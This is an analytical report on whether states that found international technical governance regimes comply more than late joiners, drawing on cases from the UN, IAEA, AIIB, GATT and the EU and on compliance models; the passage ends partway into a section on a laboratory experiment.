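# Founding membership and great-power compliance with technical governance regimes

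## What counts as founding a regime, and what counts as buy-in?

International regimes are the rules, procedures and organisations through which states govern one subject. Technical governance regimes govern a technology or infrastructure, such as radio spectrum, network standards, satellites or nuclear material. Few can force a large state to do anything, so they depend heavily on the strongest states choosing to comply. A common belief is that a power that helps to found a regime will later comply with it, while a power that arrives late, or that the others shut out, will not feel bound.

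Premier Zhou Enlai expressed a version of this belief in April 1960, when he said that an agreement made without the participation and signature of China's representative would have "no binding force whatsoever on China". Lee (1967) quoted the remark in *Treaty Relations of the People's Republic of China*, an early study of whether Beijing kept its treaties. Lee found it understandable that China might resist Western customary law, which it had no part in making, and thought treaties were a more natural source of law for China because they rest on consent. Zhou conflated consenting to an agreement with helping to write it, though a state can consent to a text it did not help write.

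On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), signing made each of them a founding member. Whether that status will change how any of them behaves depends on what "founding" and "complying" mean, and both words have several meanings.

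### Four ways to be present at the founding

A state can initiate a regime, as China did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a multilateral lender based in Beijing. The *Report on the Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), written by the bank's negotiators, says that the bank "stems from an initiative by China".

A state can also negotiate the text, whether or not it goes on to join. Eighty-two states took part in the conference on the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that the conference lasted more than a month and that seventy states signed the Statute on 26 October 1956. At least a dozen governments that had taken part in the conference therefore did not sign that day. Ten more states signed over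 the next ninety days, according to a list in Hansard (1957), the record of the British Parliament.

Original membership is a legal status, and each charter sets its own test for it. Under the United Nations' *Article 3* of the UN Charter, a state qualified if it had taken part in the San Francisco conference of 1945 or had earlier signed the wartime Declaration by United Nations, provided that it then signed and ratified the Charter. Poland qualified through the Declaration. It sent nobody to the conference because it had no generally recognised government at the time. According to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*, the delegates left a space for Poland's signature, and Poland signed on 15 October 1945. It thus became an original member without having negotiated the Charter. The IAEA Statute instead defines "initial members" as the states that signed within ninety days and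 ratified, whether or not they had attended the conference.

Last, a state can hold privileges that a charter reserves for founders. The AIIB's charter, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), gives each founding member 600 extra votes.

Founding members of the same regime can differ greatly in how much they did to found it. Twenty-two states were prospective founders of the AIIB at the first negotiating meeting, in November 2014. Another twenty-seven, including Russia, Germany and France, joined only at the fourth of the five meetings, in April 2015, and the negotiators adopted the final text on 22 May. All fifty-seven eventual participants had the same route to founding membership. A study that recorded only whether a state was a founding member would treat Germany, which joined for the last two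 meetings, the same as China, which had proposed the bank and hosted the first meeting.

From here on, this report therefore uses "founding member" only in its legal sense, to mean a state that the charter or signing terms treat as original, whatever part it played in the drafting. A "negotiating participant" is a state that took part in the drafting, and a "late joiner" is one that enters after others have fixed the rules.

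### Five steps of buy-in

Buy-in means a state's commitment to a regime, and it comes in steps. The state signs the agreement, ratifies it (which usually makes it binding), complies with the rules, complies even when that means giving up something it wants, and stays in even when the regime works against its interests. A state can stop at any step, so reaching an early one is weak evidence that it will reach the next.

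Signing a founding agreement takes little commitment. In a 2018 securities filing, the AIIB reported that three of its fifty-seven signatories had still not ratified, and that it therefore had fifty-four founding members.

Ratification can also commit a state to less than it seems to. China signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN human rights treaty, in 1997. When it later ratified the treaty, it declared that the article on forming and joining trade unions would apply consistently with its constitution, trade union law and labour law. *China CESCR Reservations and Declarations*, which reproduces the UN's treaty notes, includes the objections that the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden lodged in April 2002. All three regarded the declaration as in substance a reservation, which lets a state join a treaty while opting out of part of it. China still became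 a party, with its obligations on trade unions measured by its existing law.

The difference between complying and giving something up to comply is harder to see, and it matters most for the claim about founders. In the early 1990s, scholars whom critics called the managerial school argued that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement, and that breaches usually come from vague texts, weak administrative capacity or social and economic change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed what followed from it. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that has not cut its support for music, finds about equally few in both, and concludes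 that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States choose their treaties in the same way, and will rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

On this argument, an observer needs to measure how demanding a treaty is. Downs and his co-authors called this the depth of cooperation, meaning the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Some famous agreements are shallow by this measure. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at a time when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Even perfect compliance with such rules could show very little about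 a superpower's willingness to obey.

Depth is hard to measure, though, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues conceded that their estimates were crude, and that some later arms agreements, on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic warheads, made deep cuts without strong enforcement. They suspected that the collapse of the Soviet system explained much of this. Whether a state gave up something it wanted in order to comply is therefore always partly a judgement. The best evidence is that the state visibly dropped a programme it had under way, or clearly wanted, after the rule applied.

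Staying in a regime also demands little of a member while the regime serves its interests. Any member of the AIIB may leave by giving written notice and waiting at least six months, so continued membership in years without serious conflict mainly shows that no member had a reason to leave. How a powerful member responds when an organisation rules against it or comes under its rivals' control is better evidence of buy-in.

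Even if a founder makes real sacrifices and stays in the regime, this does not prove that founding it led the state to comply, since states may help to found only the regimes they already meant to obey.

### Coordination and restraint

How much an act of compliance reveals also depends on the kind of problem the regime addresses. In a coordination regime, each state gains by following the common rule as long as the others do. Radio frequencies are the standard example. Suppose two neighbours each get a benefit of 3 when both keep to the same frequency plan and nothing when their transmitters interfere. If one state departs from the plan while the other keeps to it, its benefit falls from 3 to 0, so neither has any reason to cheat, though they may have quarrelled bitterly over which plan to adopt.

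In a restraint regime each state could gain by secretly breaking the rule. Take two rivals that get 3 each from a mutual limit on warships and 1 each from an arms race. If one builds in secret while the other holds back, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now the temptation never goes away, and something has to outweigh it. Often this is the prospect of retaliation. Let g be what a state gains by cheating for one period, ℓ what it loses in each later period of punishment, T the number of those periods, and δ the weight that it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Cheating does not pay as long as

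g ≤ ℓ(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

As a treaty gets deeper, g grows faster than the benefits of cooperation that a punished state would lose. Downs and his co-authors give an example in which two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and δ is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs only two periods of punishment to hold, but even permanent punishment can't support a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The calculation doesn't include who wrote the treaty, so anyone who thinks that founding matters in a restraint regime has to say which of these quantities it changes, or what it adds to them.

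The Washington Naval Treaty shows founders yielding to the temptation. The five leading naval powers negotiated it among themselves in 1921 and 1922. It allowed them to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, as did an Italian cruiser, and Japan's violations were systematic and often secret. These cases refute the strong claim that founders comply, but not the weaker claim that founders comply more than late joiners would have, because the treaty had no late joiners for comparison.

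The two distinctions do not always match. SALT was a restraint regime that required little restraint, and a coordination regime can contain a rule that some member badly wants to break. As a rough guide, however, both founders and late joiners can be expected to comply with a coordination regime. A founder's compliance with one is therefore only weak evidence that founding helped, though a late joiner's compliance is evidence that founding is not necessary.

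### Which China?

Much of the evidence comes from China, but two different governments have represented China in the older organisations. The Republic of China was one of the four sponsors of the San Francisco conference. It signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, ratified it that September, and obtained a permanent seat on the Security Council. After the Communists won the civil war and proclaimed the People's Republic in 1949, the defeated government moved to Taiwan and kept the Chinese seat for another twenty-two years. Hansard also lists China among the states that signed the IAEA Statute in 1956, when the government in Taipei signed for China.

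The General Assembly changed the arrangement on 25 October 1971. It first rejected a motion to treat the matter as an "important question", which would have required a two-thirds majority. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its history of the episode, gives the vote as 59 to 55, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted Resolution 2758. U Thant's *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (1971) reports the vote as 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution restored "all its rights" to the People's Republic, recognised its representatives as the only lawful ones, and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and its related organisations. Other bodies followed, including the International Telecommunication Union, whose council adopted a resolution on the "Representation of China" at its May–June 1972 session, according to the ITU's list of council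 resolutions.

In law, then, no new member had joined. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), describes 1949 as a new government replacing an old one within the same country, and on that basis counts China as a founding member of the UN. (The ministry also reads the resolution as settling the status of Taiwan. The United States disputes this, and the text does not mention Taiwan. The dispute makes no difference to the question of founding.)

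Beijing was more selective about the obligations that came with the past. In September 1972 it told the UN that it would examine multilateral treaties from before 1949 before deciding whether to recognise them, and that everything Taipei had signed in China's name since 1 October 1949 was null and void. This selectivity was clearer still in its approach to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade agreement of 1947. China was an original signatory, and the government in Taipei withdrew in 1950. Beijing never accepted the withdrawal as legal, according to SUNS (1984), a Geneva trade news service. In the 1980s Beijing asked to resume its original membership. The 1947 terms exempted certain laws already in force that year, and Beijing wanted the cut-off moved to the date of its return. Members of the working party, whose exchanges are in GATT's *Examination of the Foreign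 Trade Regime* (1988), wondered how it could claim both the old membership and a new date. The Chinese representative replied that so much had changed in the meantime that a "non-retroactive approach" was in everyone's interest. The request did not succeed in that form, and China entered GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization, in 2001 after fifteen years of talks.

In *China's Reform and Opening-Up and Its Move to International Institutions*, the legal scholar Yun Zhao calls China a permanent member of the Security Council since 1945 and, soon after in the text, a "latecomer". Both descriptions are right, in different senses. Here, "China" means the People's Republic, and the Republic of China is named in full. Where states fixed a regime's rules before Beijing took the Chinese seat, China counts as a late joiner with inherited founding status.

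This history helps test the claim. The government in Beijing has the title of founder and a veto at the UN, but it neither initiated the organisation nor negotiated the Charter. If buy-in comes from the title or the privileges, China should behave there like the other founders, but if it comes from having done the drafting, China should behave more like the states that joined later.

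## How could presence at the founding raise later compliance?

A simple model helps to keep the possible causes apart. Suppose that a rule on some technology can fall anywhere on a line from 0 to 1. At 0 a state must open all its work to inspectors, and at 1 it may keep everything closed. Let x be the rule that the state would choose for itself and r the rule that the regime actually has. The state complies if

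b + s ≥ k|x − r|.

On the left, b is the benefit the state gets from the regime by complying, and s, the ownership effect, is any extra willingness to comply that comes from having taken part, with the content of the rules held fixed. On the right, k is how much the state loses for each unit of distance between the rule it wants and the rule it has.

Suppose a state wants to keep most of its work closed, with x = 0.8, k = 10, b = 4 and s = 0. If other states write the rule without it and settle on r = 0.2, the state loses 6 by obeying, more than the 4 the regime is worth to it, so it breaches. If it attends and persuades the others to raise r to 0.5, the loss falls to 3 and it complies. Its presence therefore secures its compliance without any ownership effect. A late joiner with the same preferences would obey the 0.5 rule just as readily.

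### Better terms and more votes

Founders can shape the rules to suit themselves. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out the managerial view and put much weight on the negotiations. They argue that when breaches are endemic, the original bargain probably did not reflect the interests of the states living under it. Even weak states can gain from taking part in the negotiations. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, landlocked and "geographically disadvantaged" states, including Nepal, Uganda and Switzerland, formed a bloc that held a crucial position.

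If better terms explain a founder's compliance, the founder should obey the clauses it won and resist the ones it lost. The effect should last only as long as the founder's interests stay the same. Suppose the technology becomes more valuable to the state's armed forces, and x rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The state now loses 5 by obeying the rule of 0.5, and it breaches unless s is at least 1. The Law of the Sea talks show how far a founder's preferences can move. The United States sponsored the talks, which lasted more than ten years, and then a new American administration rejected the result.

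Terms that suit one founder may also drive away another state. A state whose ideal rule is 0 bears a burden of 2 under a rule of 0.2 and complies, but under a rule of 0.5 the burden rises to 5 and it breaches. A regime that brings a reluctant power into the drafting can therefore lose the members that wanted a stricter rule.

Votes, vetoes and seats let a founder keep influencing r after the text is finished. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2007) gives the example of the International Monetary Fund. Some amendments to its charter bind every member, including those that voted against, once three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes, approve. Any state or bloc with more than 15 percent of the votes can therefore block them. A seat on the Fund's governing board also gives influence, because the board can interpret the charter. In 1952 it used this power to decide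 whether the Fund could make lending depend on a borrower's economic performance.

If a state complies because of its votes, it should want to protect its share of them, and it should comply less after losing a decision it could once have blocked. Helfer argues that imposing new obligations on a state without its acceptance makes defection more likely, even if the state had earlier agreed to the procedure. The effect of votes on compliance should weaken when new members or a growing rival dilute the founder's share, however recent the founding. This effect also doesn't depend on having helped draft the rules, since a state that joins late can hold the same votes, as Beijing does at the UN.

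### Legitimacy

Zhou Enlai's 1960 complaint was about authority, which neither better terms nor more votes fully explain. Franck's *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* defines legitimacy as the quality that leads people to believe a rule is fair because its makers and interpreters followed the right process. International law relies heavily on this belief. In the model, legitimacy would raise s.

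Franck lists four signs of a legitimate rule: determinacy (the text is clear), symbolic validation (ceremony and pedigree mark it as authoritative), coherence (it treats like cases alike), and adherence (it fits the community's wider rules about how to make rules). Taking part in the drafting is not one of them. Consent matters in this theory as a condition that lawyers have historically thought necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, but a late joiner also consents when it ratifies. The theory therefore supports Zhou on consent but not much on authorship. It can explain an ownership effect only with the added assumption that a state may regard any process that excluded it as the wrong process, even after it joins.

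Adding drafters can even make a rule less legitimate by the first of these tests. The 1958 convention on the continental shelf defined the shelf as extending to a depth of 200 metres, or farther if the depth of the water allowed exploitation. Franck thinks this was in a sense no rule at all, because the parties had used an elastic formula to cover their disagreements. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention replaced it with distances and measurements of sediment. A large conference can therefore produce a precise text, though this one took many years.

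Evidence for this route would be a founder that obeys clauses it had opposed, even when they hurt its interests, because it accepts how the conference reached them. It would be equally strong evidence if a state refused a rule it would otherwise have liked because others wrote it. Complaints about procedure are much weaker evidence, since a state that dislikes a rule for selfish reasons has an incentive to complain about the process instead. Any sense of ownership should fade when a new government rejects its predecessor's work, or when other members break the rules without being punished.

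### Officials and what they learn

Some of the best evidence for an ownership effect concerns individual officials. Chayes and Chayes quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec as saying that for most of GATT's first decade its meetings resembled a reunion of the drafters, and that breaking rules they had helped to write "could not help being personally embarrassing" to them. If embarrassment is the mechanism, the effect should be strongest where a country keeps sending the same people, and disappear as they retire. A founding state whose drafters have all left office would then be in much the same position as a late joiner.

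Years of meeting their counterparts may also change officials, a process political scientists call socialisation. Johnston (2001) complained in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* that scholars had seldom explained how this works, partly because changes in what a state wants are hard to observe. *Social States* then tested three processes on China's conduct in security institutions between 1980 and 2000. Newcomers may copy what others do because they don't yet know how to behave (mimicking). They may conform to gain status or avoid disapproval, without changing what they want (social influence). Or they may come to want something different (persuasion).

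These processes should produce different behavior. A mimicking state will adopt a regime's forms and vocabulary before it has worked out where its interests lie, and may stop once it has. A state under social influence should comply most in front of an audience whose good opinion it values, and less in secret or when that audience is divided. A persuaded state should comply even when no one is watching, and its officials should argue for the regime inside their own government. In the model, persuasion moves x towards r, while social influence adds to the benefit of complying as long as others are watching.

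Socialisation does not require a state to be a founder, since officials from states that join late also learn by attending. China was a newcomer to most of the institutions that Johnston studied. *Pathways to socialisation* argues that China in peacekeeping and Russia in development aid first rejected the prevailing norms and later absorbed them, because they were competing with Western powers for status. If so, even rivalry can lead a state to absorb norms, and founders gain at most an earlier start on socialisation.

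### Agencies and firms

Negotiating a treaty also gives people at home a stake in it. Before the talks on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the ozone layer, the State Department had to clear the American position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the environmental and space agencies, the budget office and several others. Chayes and Chayes note that officials who prepare such positions may later be responsible for running the agreement. Once the rule exists, a bureaucracy tends to follow it by routine, and anyone who proposes to break it has to persuade the others.

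The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union shows both the strength and the limits of this. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a space-based missile defence, and Congress insisted that testing stay within the traditional reading of the treaty. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each proposed test against intricate internal rules. The unit applied them conscientiously, according to Chayes and Chayes, but it approved tests because of design limits that outsiders could not necessarily see. The rules were classified, and the Soviet Union never saw them.

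Firms can acquire a similar stake by building products to a common standard, or by buying equipment that they then want their competitors to buy too. In the model these interests raise b, and they may lower k, since a state that has already adapted has less left to change to keep complying. But other firms may want the rules broken. Downs and colleagues blame domestic lobbies for most violations of GATT. Their examples include American quotas on sugar, Canadian limits on exports of unprocessed salmon and herring, and Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus imports. The United States and Canada were original parties to GATT and Japan joined in 1955, so domestic lobbying led both founders and a later member to break the rules.

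Where domestic interests explain compliance, the agencies and firms with those interests should visibly lobby against a breach, and compliance should survive a change of leader. The effect should grow for some years after the founding, until a new technology makes the old equipment or expertise worthless. A late joiner can develop the same interests some years later, so the founder's advantage should shrink the longer both are members.

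### Selection and shallow rules

All five routes assume that being present changed something, but a selection effect can make founders comply more than late joiners even if it changed nothing, because the founders already meant to obey. Suppose that five states would choose rules of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and that everyone correctly expects a rule of 0.2. With b = 4, k = 10 and no ownership effect, the first three would comply whether or not they attended, and the last two would breach. If only the first three take part and the others join later, every founder complies and every late joiner breaches, even though founding caused none of the difference.

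Existing members may also select who joins. Downs and colleagues suggest that a regime might admit only states that will seldom need to break its rules, so that its members can set and enforce a more demanding standard. They don't know whether governments face this choice between stricter rules and wider membership. If governments do, high compliance among a small group of founders may only reflect which states the organisers chose.

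States choose rules as well as partners, which is why Downs and colleagues distrust high rates of compliance. One of their examples of a shallow agreement is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that the treaty codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make. In the model, moving r from 0.2 to 0.5 halves the distance between the rule and what the state wants, which raises compliance by making the rule shallower. The shallower rule may still achieve more, since a state that obeys a rule of 0.5 has changed its behaviour more than one that ignores a rule of 0.2.

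Chayes and Chayes had made the opposing case three years earlier. They thought nobody could measure compliance, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They proposed, as a useful working assumption, that states generally tend to comply, and they attributed most apparent breaches to ambiguity, incapacity or delay. For instance, four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it covered. Most of the others were developing countries that could not gather the data without help.

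They also anticipated part of the later criticism and accepted it. They wrote that if compliance is doubtful, important parties may refuse strict rules and the negotiators may settle for looser ones. But they saw a loose agreement as a possible first step. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no substantive limits, the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut by 2000, and in June 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption by the same date. A founder's response to such tightening is better evidence of its commitment than its compliance with the easy first text.

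Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. The regime then switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. The managerial school credits better design and transparency. Downs and colleagues respond that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Neither school attributes the improvement to who drafted the rules.

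Downs and colleagues' account probably fits great powers better, at least where a rule restrains the government's own conduct, because such states rarely lack the lawyers or the money to obey. The managerial account is more convincing where a government must control private firms. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, both of which had controls on such exports. If ambiguity and incapacity are the main causes of breach, presence at the founding could still help, because a participant can ask for clearer wording or a longer transition. But these are again better terms, which considerate drafters could also grant to an absent state.

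### Five explanations for the same conduct

In the earlier example, a state obtained a rule of 0.5, but its own preference has since drifted to 1.0. It would lose 5 and gain 4 by obeying, so it should breach. If it complies anyway, an ownership effect of 1 would explain this, but so would a suitable change through any of the other routes.

| Possible explanation | Change in the model | Cost of obeying | b + s |
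|---|---|---|---|
| None | x = 1.0, r = 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Better terms at the founding | r was 0.6 from the start | 4 | 4 |
| Votes | The state gets r amended to 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Legitimacy | s rises to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Persuasion of officials | x moves back to 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Agencies and firms | b rises to 5 | 5 | 5 |

Compliance alone therefore cannot show which route led to it. An observer can read r from the treaty, which helps show whether better terms or votes played a part. The other variables are harder to determine, because b and s enter the condition only as a sum and x is what a government privately wants.

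An ownership effect is also visible only within a narrow range. With b = 4 and s = 1, it changes the state's conduct only if the burden of obeying is more than 4 and no more than 5. Below that range the state would have complied anyway, and above it the state breaches despite its attachment to the rule. A founder's breach, like Japan's under the Washington Naval Treaty, therefore shows that any sense of ownership was too weak to prevent the breach, but not that it was absent.

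The most useful comparison is between a founder and a late joiner that have similar interests and are bound by the same rule when obeying it has become burdensome for both. Such pairs are rare among great powers, but a statistical study of many states and treaties can at least try to control for interests and treaty content and test whether states that took part in the founding behave differently.

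## Do states that help negotiate an agreement comply with it more?

In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz asked whether states that send more diplomats to a negotiation are more likely to accept the resulting treaty. They studied 52 multilateral treaties adopted between 1990 and 2005, on subjects ranging from sugar to nuclear terrorism. Every treaty was open to all states and required signature and ratification as separate steps. They did not measure whether states complied afterwards, so their results concern only these two early steps.

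One theory is that negotiating a treaty creates "ties that bind" diplomats. A diplomat who sees her own wording in a treaty has a professional stake in its success, and one who has traded concessions with colleagues feels obliged to honour the deal. Both should then urge their governments to sign. The deputy head of Brazil's delegation to the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on the safety of genetically modified organisms, wrote that Brazil was happy with one article because it reproduced, almost word for word, instructions that the delegation had received from home but had hesitated to propose. This fits the theory, but Brazil had also got the terms it wanted.

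Because no one can measure how much of a treaty each state wrote, Elsig and Milewicz used the number of people representing the state as a proxy. For all 52 treaties, they used the size of each state's mission to the UN in New York. For 13 prominent treaties, they also used the size of each national delegation at or near the start of the talks. They then fitted Cox hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state will sign in a given year if it has not yet done so, and the factor by which each characteristic of the state multiplies that chance.

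| One extra person | Change in likelihood of signing | Change in likelihood of ratifying |
|---|---|---|
| At the UN mission (52 treaties) | +0.8% to +1.9% | −0.1% to +0.5% |
| At the talks (13 treaties) | +1.5% to +5.3% | −0.3% to +2.2% |

The ranges come from models with different control variables. The effect on signing was statistically significant in every model. The effect on ratifying was significant only in the models that left out democracy, wealth and type of legal system.

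The small percentage increases for each delegate compound. The United States sent an average of twelve delegates to the talks on the prominent treaties. On these estimates, a state with twelve delegates is between 1.2 and 1.9 times as likely to sign in a given year as an otherwise similar state with none. Most delegations were much smaller, however, and a state at the 90th percentile of delegation size was only 1.05 to 1.17 times as likely to sign as one at the 10th.

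Even the effect on signing may not come from taking part, because a state that already wants a treaty has good reason to send more people to negotiate it. Elsig and Milewicz reply that delegation size is only weakly correlated with national power (0.21), so it does not merely reflect how interested powerful states were beforehand. But selection is still possible, since a small island state that cares deeply about the climate may also send a large team. The estimate for the prominent treaties also falls from 5.3 to 1.5 percent as controls are added, which suggests that much of the raw association reflects other characteristics of the states that send large delegations.

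The gap between signing and ratifying suggests that any attachment created by negotiating an agreement is limited to the negotiators. Diplomats advise their governments on whether to sign, but parliaments, opposition parties and interest groups have more say over ratification. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of states that had signed a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131, but many of them were slow to ratify it. The United States signed both the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the statute of the International Criminal Court, but ratified neither.

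### What the treaty asks for

A treaty's content may matter more for ratification than who attended the talks. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, compares more than 200 global environmental treaties to test the common view that deeper agreements attract fewer states. "Participation" here means ratifying a treaty, not helping to negotiate it.

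Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer ratifications, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Treaties that offered financial or technical assistance attracted more ratifications, as did those with procedures for settling disputes. The researchers conclude that governments need not always weaken a treaty to get more states to join.

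Drafters can also offer assistance to states that never attended the talks. The finding on monitoring may not apply to arms control, where inspectors might see military secrets. The comparison covers only treaties that governments concluded, and Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that governments may never negotiate over some of the hardest problems.

### Does a commitment change what a state does?

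Ratification is not evidence that a treaty changed a state's conduct. Political scientists have debated this using evidence from the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept Article VIII of its charter promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied which governments made this commitment and which kept it, and argued that they complied out of concern for their reputations.

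The governments that accepted Article VIII may have been those that meant to keep payments open anyway. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) argued that a fair test must account for every reason a government signs, including reasons researchers cannot observe. They can observe a country's trade and reserves, for example, but not how determined its finance minister is. After correcting statistically for such hidden reasons, von Stein found that the commitment itself had little effect. On this view, the treaty mainly screens out states that are unwilling to comply.

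Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accepted that selection was a real problem but argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, attracting states already inclined to comply and still getting them to comply more. They also objected that von Stein's correction depended on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed, and that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of estimates.

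The reply is right that evidence of screening does not show that a treaty has no other effect. But von Stein's objection still shifts the burden of proof to those who claim such an effect. Any correction for unobserved differences between states rests on assumptions, so statistics alone are unlikely to settle the question. This problem is worse for founding members, because a regime usually has few of them and they volunteered.

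Warren and co-authors later returned to Article VIII and found that the effect of signing depended on whether the government had shifted to the left or right. A commitment may therefore influence a later government differently, even though the legal obligation is the same.

### Founders and newcomers in the European Union

The European Union provides a direct test of whether founding members comply more than later ones. In the 1950s, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the communities that became the EU, and other states joined in several rounds from 1973. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can open proceedings against a member it suspects of breaking EU law. If early talks fail, it sends a "reasoned opinion", a formal finding of breach, and can then take the member to court.

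Börzel (2021), in *Why Noncompliance*, used the number of reasoned opinions to compare members between 1978 and 2017. Among the fifteen states that had joined by 1995, researchers broadly agree on the best and worst performers:

| Record | Founders | Later entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Netherlands | Denmark, Finland, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Middle | Germany, Luxembourg | Austria, Ireland, Spain |
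| Worst | Belgium, France, Italy | Greece, Portugal |

Half of the founders are among the worst performers, compared with two of the nine later entrants. Italy has the worst record of all.

*Larger and more law abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier 2017) compares each group of new EU members during its first decade with the median older member in the same years. Using the same years accounts for the growth of EU law, which expanded more than tenfold between 1978 and 2010 and gave every member more rules to break. The newcomers complied better than the older members in three of the four enlargement rounds. The exception was the southern round of the 1980s, when Greece, Spain and Portugal joined. By their sixth year, these states averaged more than twice as many reasoned opinions as the older members.

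Of the EU's enlargements, the eastern round of 2004 and 2007 is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that founding members comply more. The twelve states that joined, most of them formerly communist, had to adopt the whole body of EU law, which other states had written, and many had weak administrations. They nevertheless received fewer reasoned opinions than the older members.

Börzel and Sedelmeier attribute this to the conditions the EU set for entry. Candidates had to bring their laws into line with EU law before joining, and the EU monitored their progress. This process gave them officials who specialised in EU law and may have taught their governments to associate compliance with being a worthy member. The statistical support is mixed. The conditions had no significant effect in one of the three main models, and in another their significance depended on which control variable was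 included. The test also cannot separate the effect of the conditions from that of anything else specific to the eastern enlargement.

The newcomers' good record has other possible explanations. The Commission may treat new members leniently at first, but the records of countries that joined in earlier rounds stayed fairly stable after the first decade. Temporary exemptions from EU law explain little, since the eastern round had relatively few and they ended fairly quickly. A more serious worry is that the eastern members copied EU rules into their statute books and then ignored them. Some studies of social policy found this, but a comparison of 24 directives (EU laws that each member must write into its own law) found that the gap between law and practice was no wider in the new members than in the old, except in social policy.

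The Commission does not detect every breach, and it relies heavily on complaints from citizens and firms. Börzel and Sedelmeier see no evidence that this systematically favours particular members. Even so, a count of reasoned opinions is better evidence of how many breaches the Commission detects than of how many occur.

A closer comparison is between the large states of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, which had similar voting power in the EU. The United Kingdom, the only one of the four to join late, had the best compliance record. Börzel attributes the differences to power, administrative capacity and domestic politics. In a regression on the fifteen older members, each extra point on a rescaled index of voting power was associated with about 7 percent more reasoned opinions, and each extra point of bureaucratic quality with about 4 percent fewer. France and Italy had inefficient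 administrations, while Germany and the United Kingdom were better run.

Public hostility to the EU was also associated with fewer breaches, the opposite of what we would expect if perceived legitimacy drove compliance. Börzel suggests that British governments could use public hostility at home to obtain less burdensome rules or opt out altogether. If so, Britain complied partly because it had won better terms as a late joiner. It left the EU in 2020 despite its good compliance record.

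The EU comparison tests founding status better than it tests authorship. The six founders wrote the original treaties, but every member helps negotiate new laws after joining. Denmark has therefore helped negotiate most of the laws it complies with so well. A better test of authorship is whether states comply less with laws they voted against or abstained on. In Börzel's review of studies on this question, some reported more breaches, some fewer and some no difference.

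One result fits better with the idea that taking part helps. EU members whose regions have more authority broke EU law less often, even though powerful regions could obstruct it. Börzel suggests this may be because regions such as the German *Länder* help to shape the national position before a law passes, and so have less reason to resist it later. The regions may feel some ownership of the law, or they may equally have got rules they found acceptable.

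### A vote in the laboratory

Evidence from outside international politics also suggests that people follow rules better when they helped make them. Farmers, for example, break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves. But villages that write their own rules may be more cooperative to begin with. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment designed to remove this selection effect.

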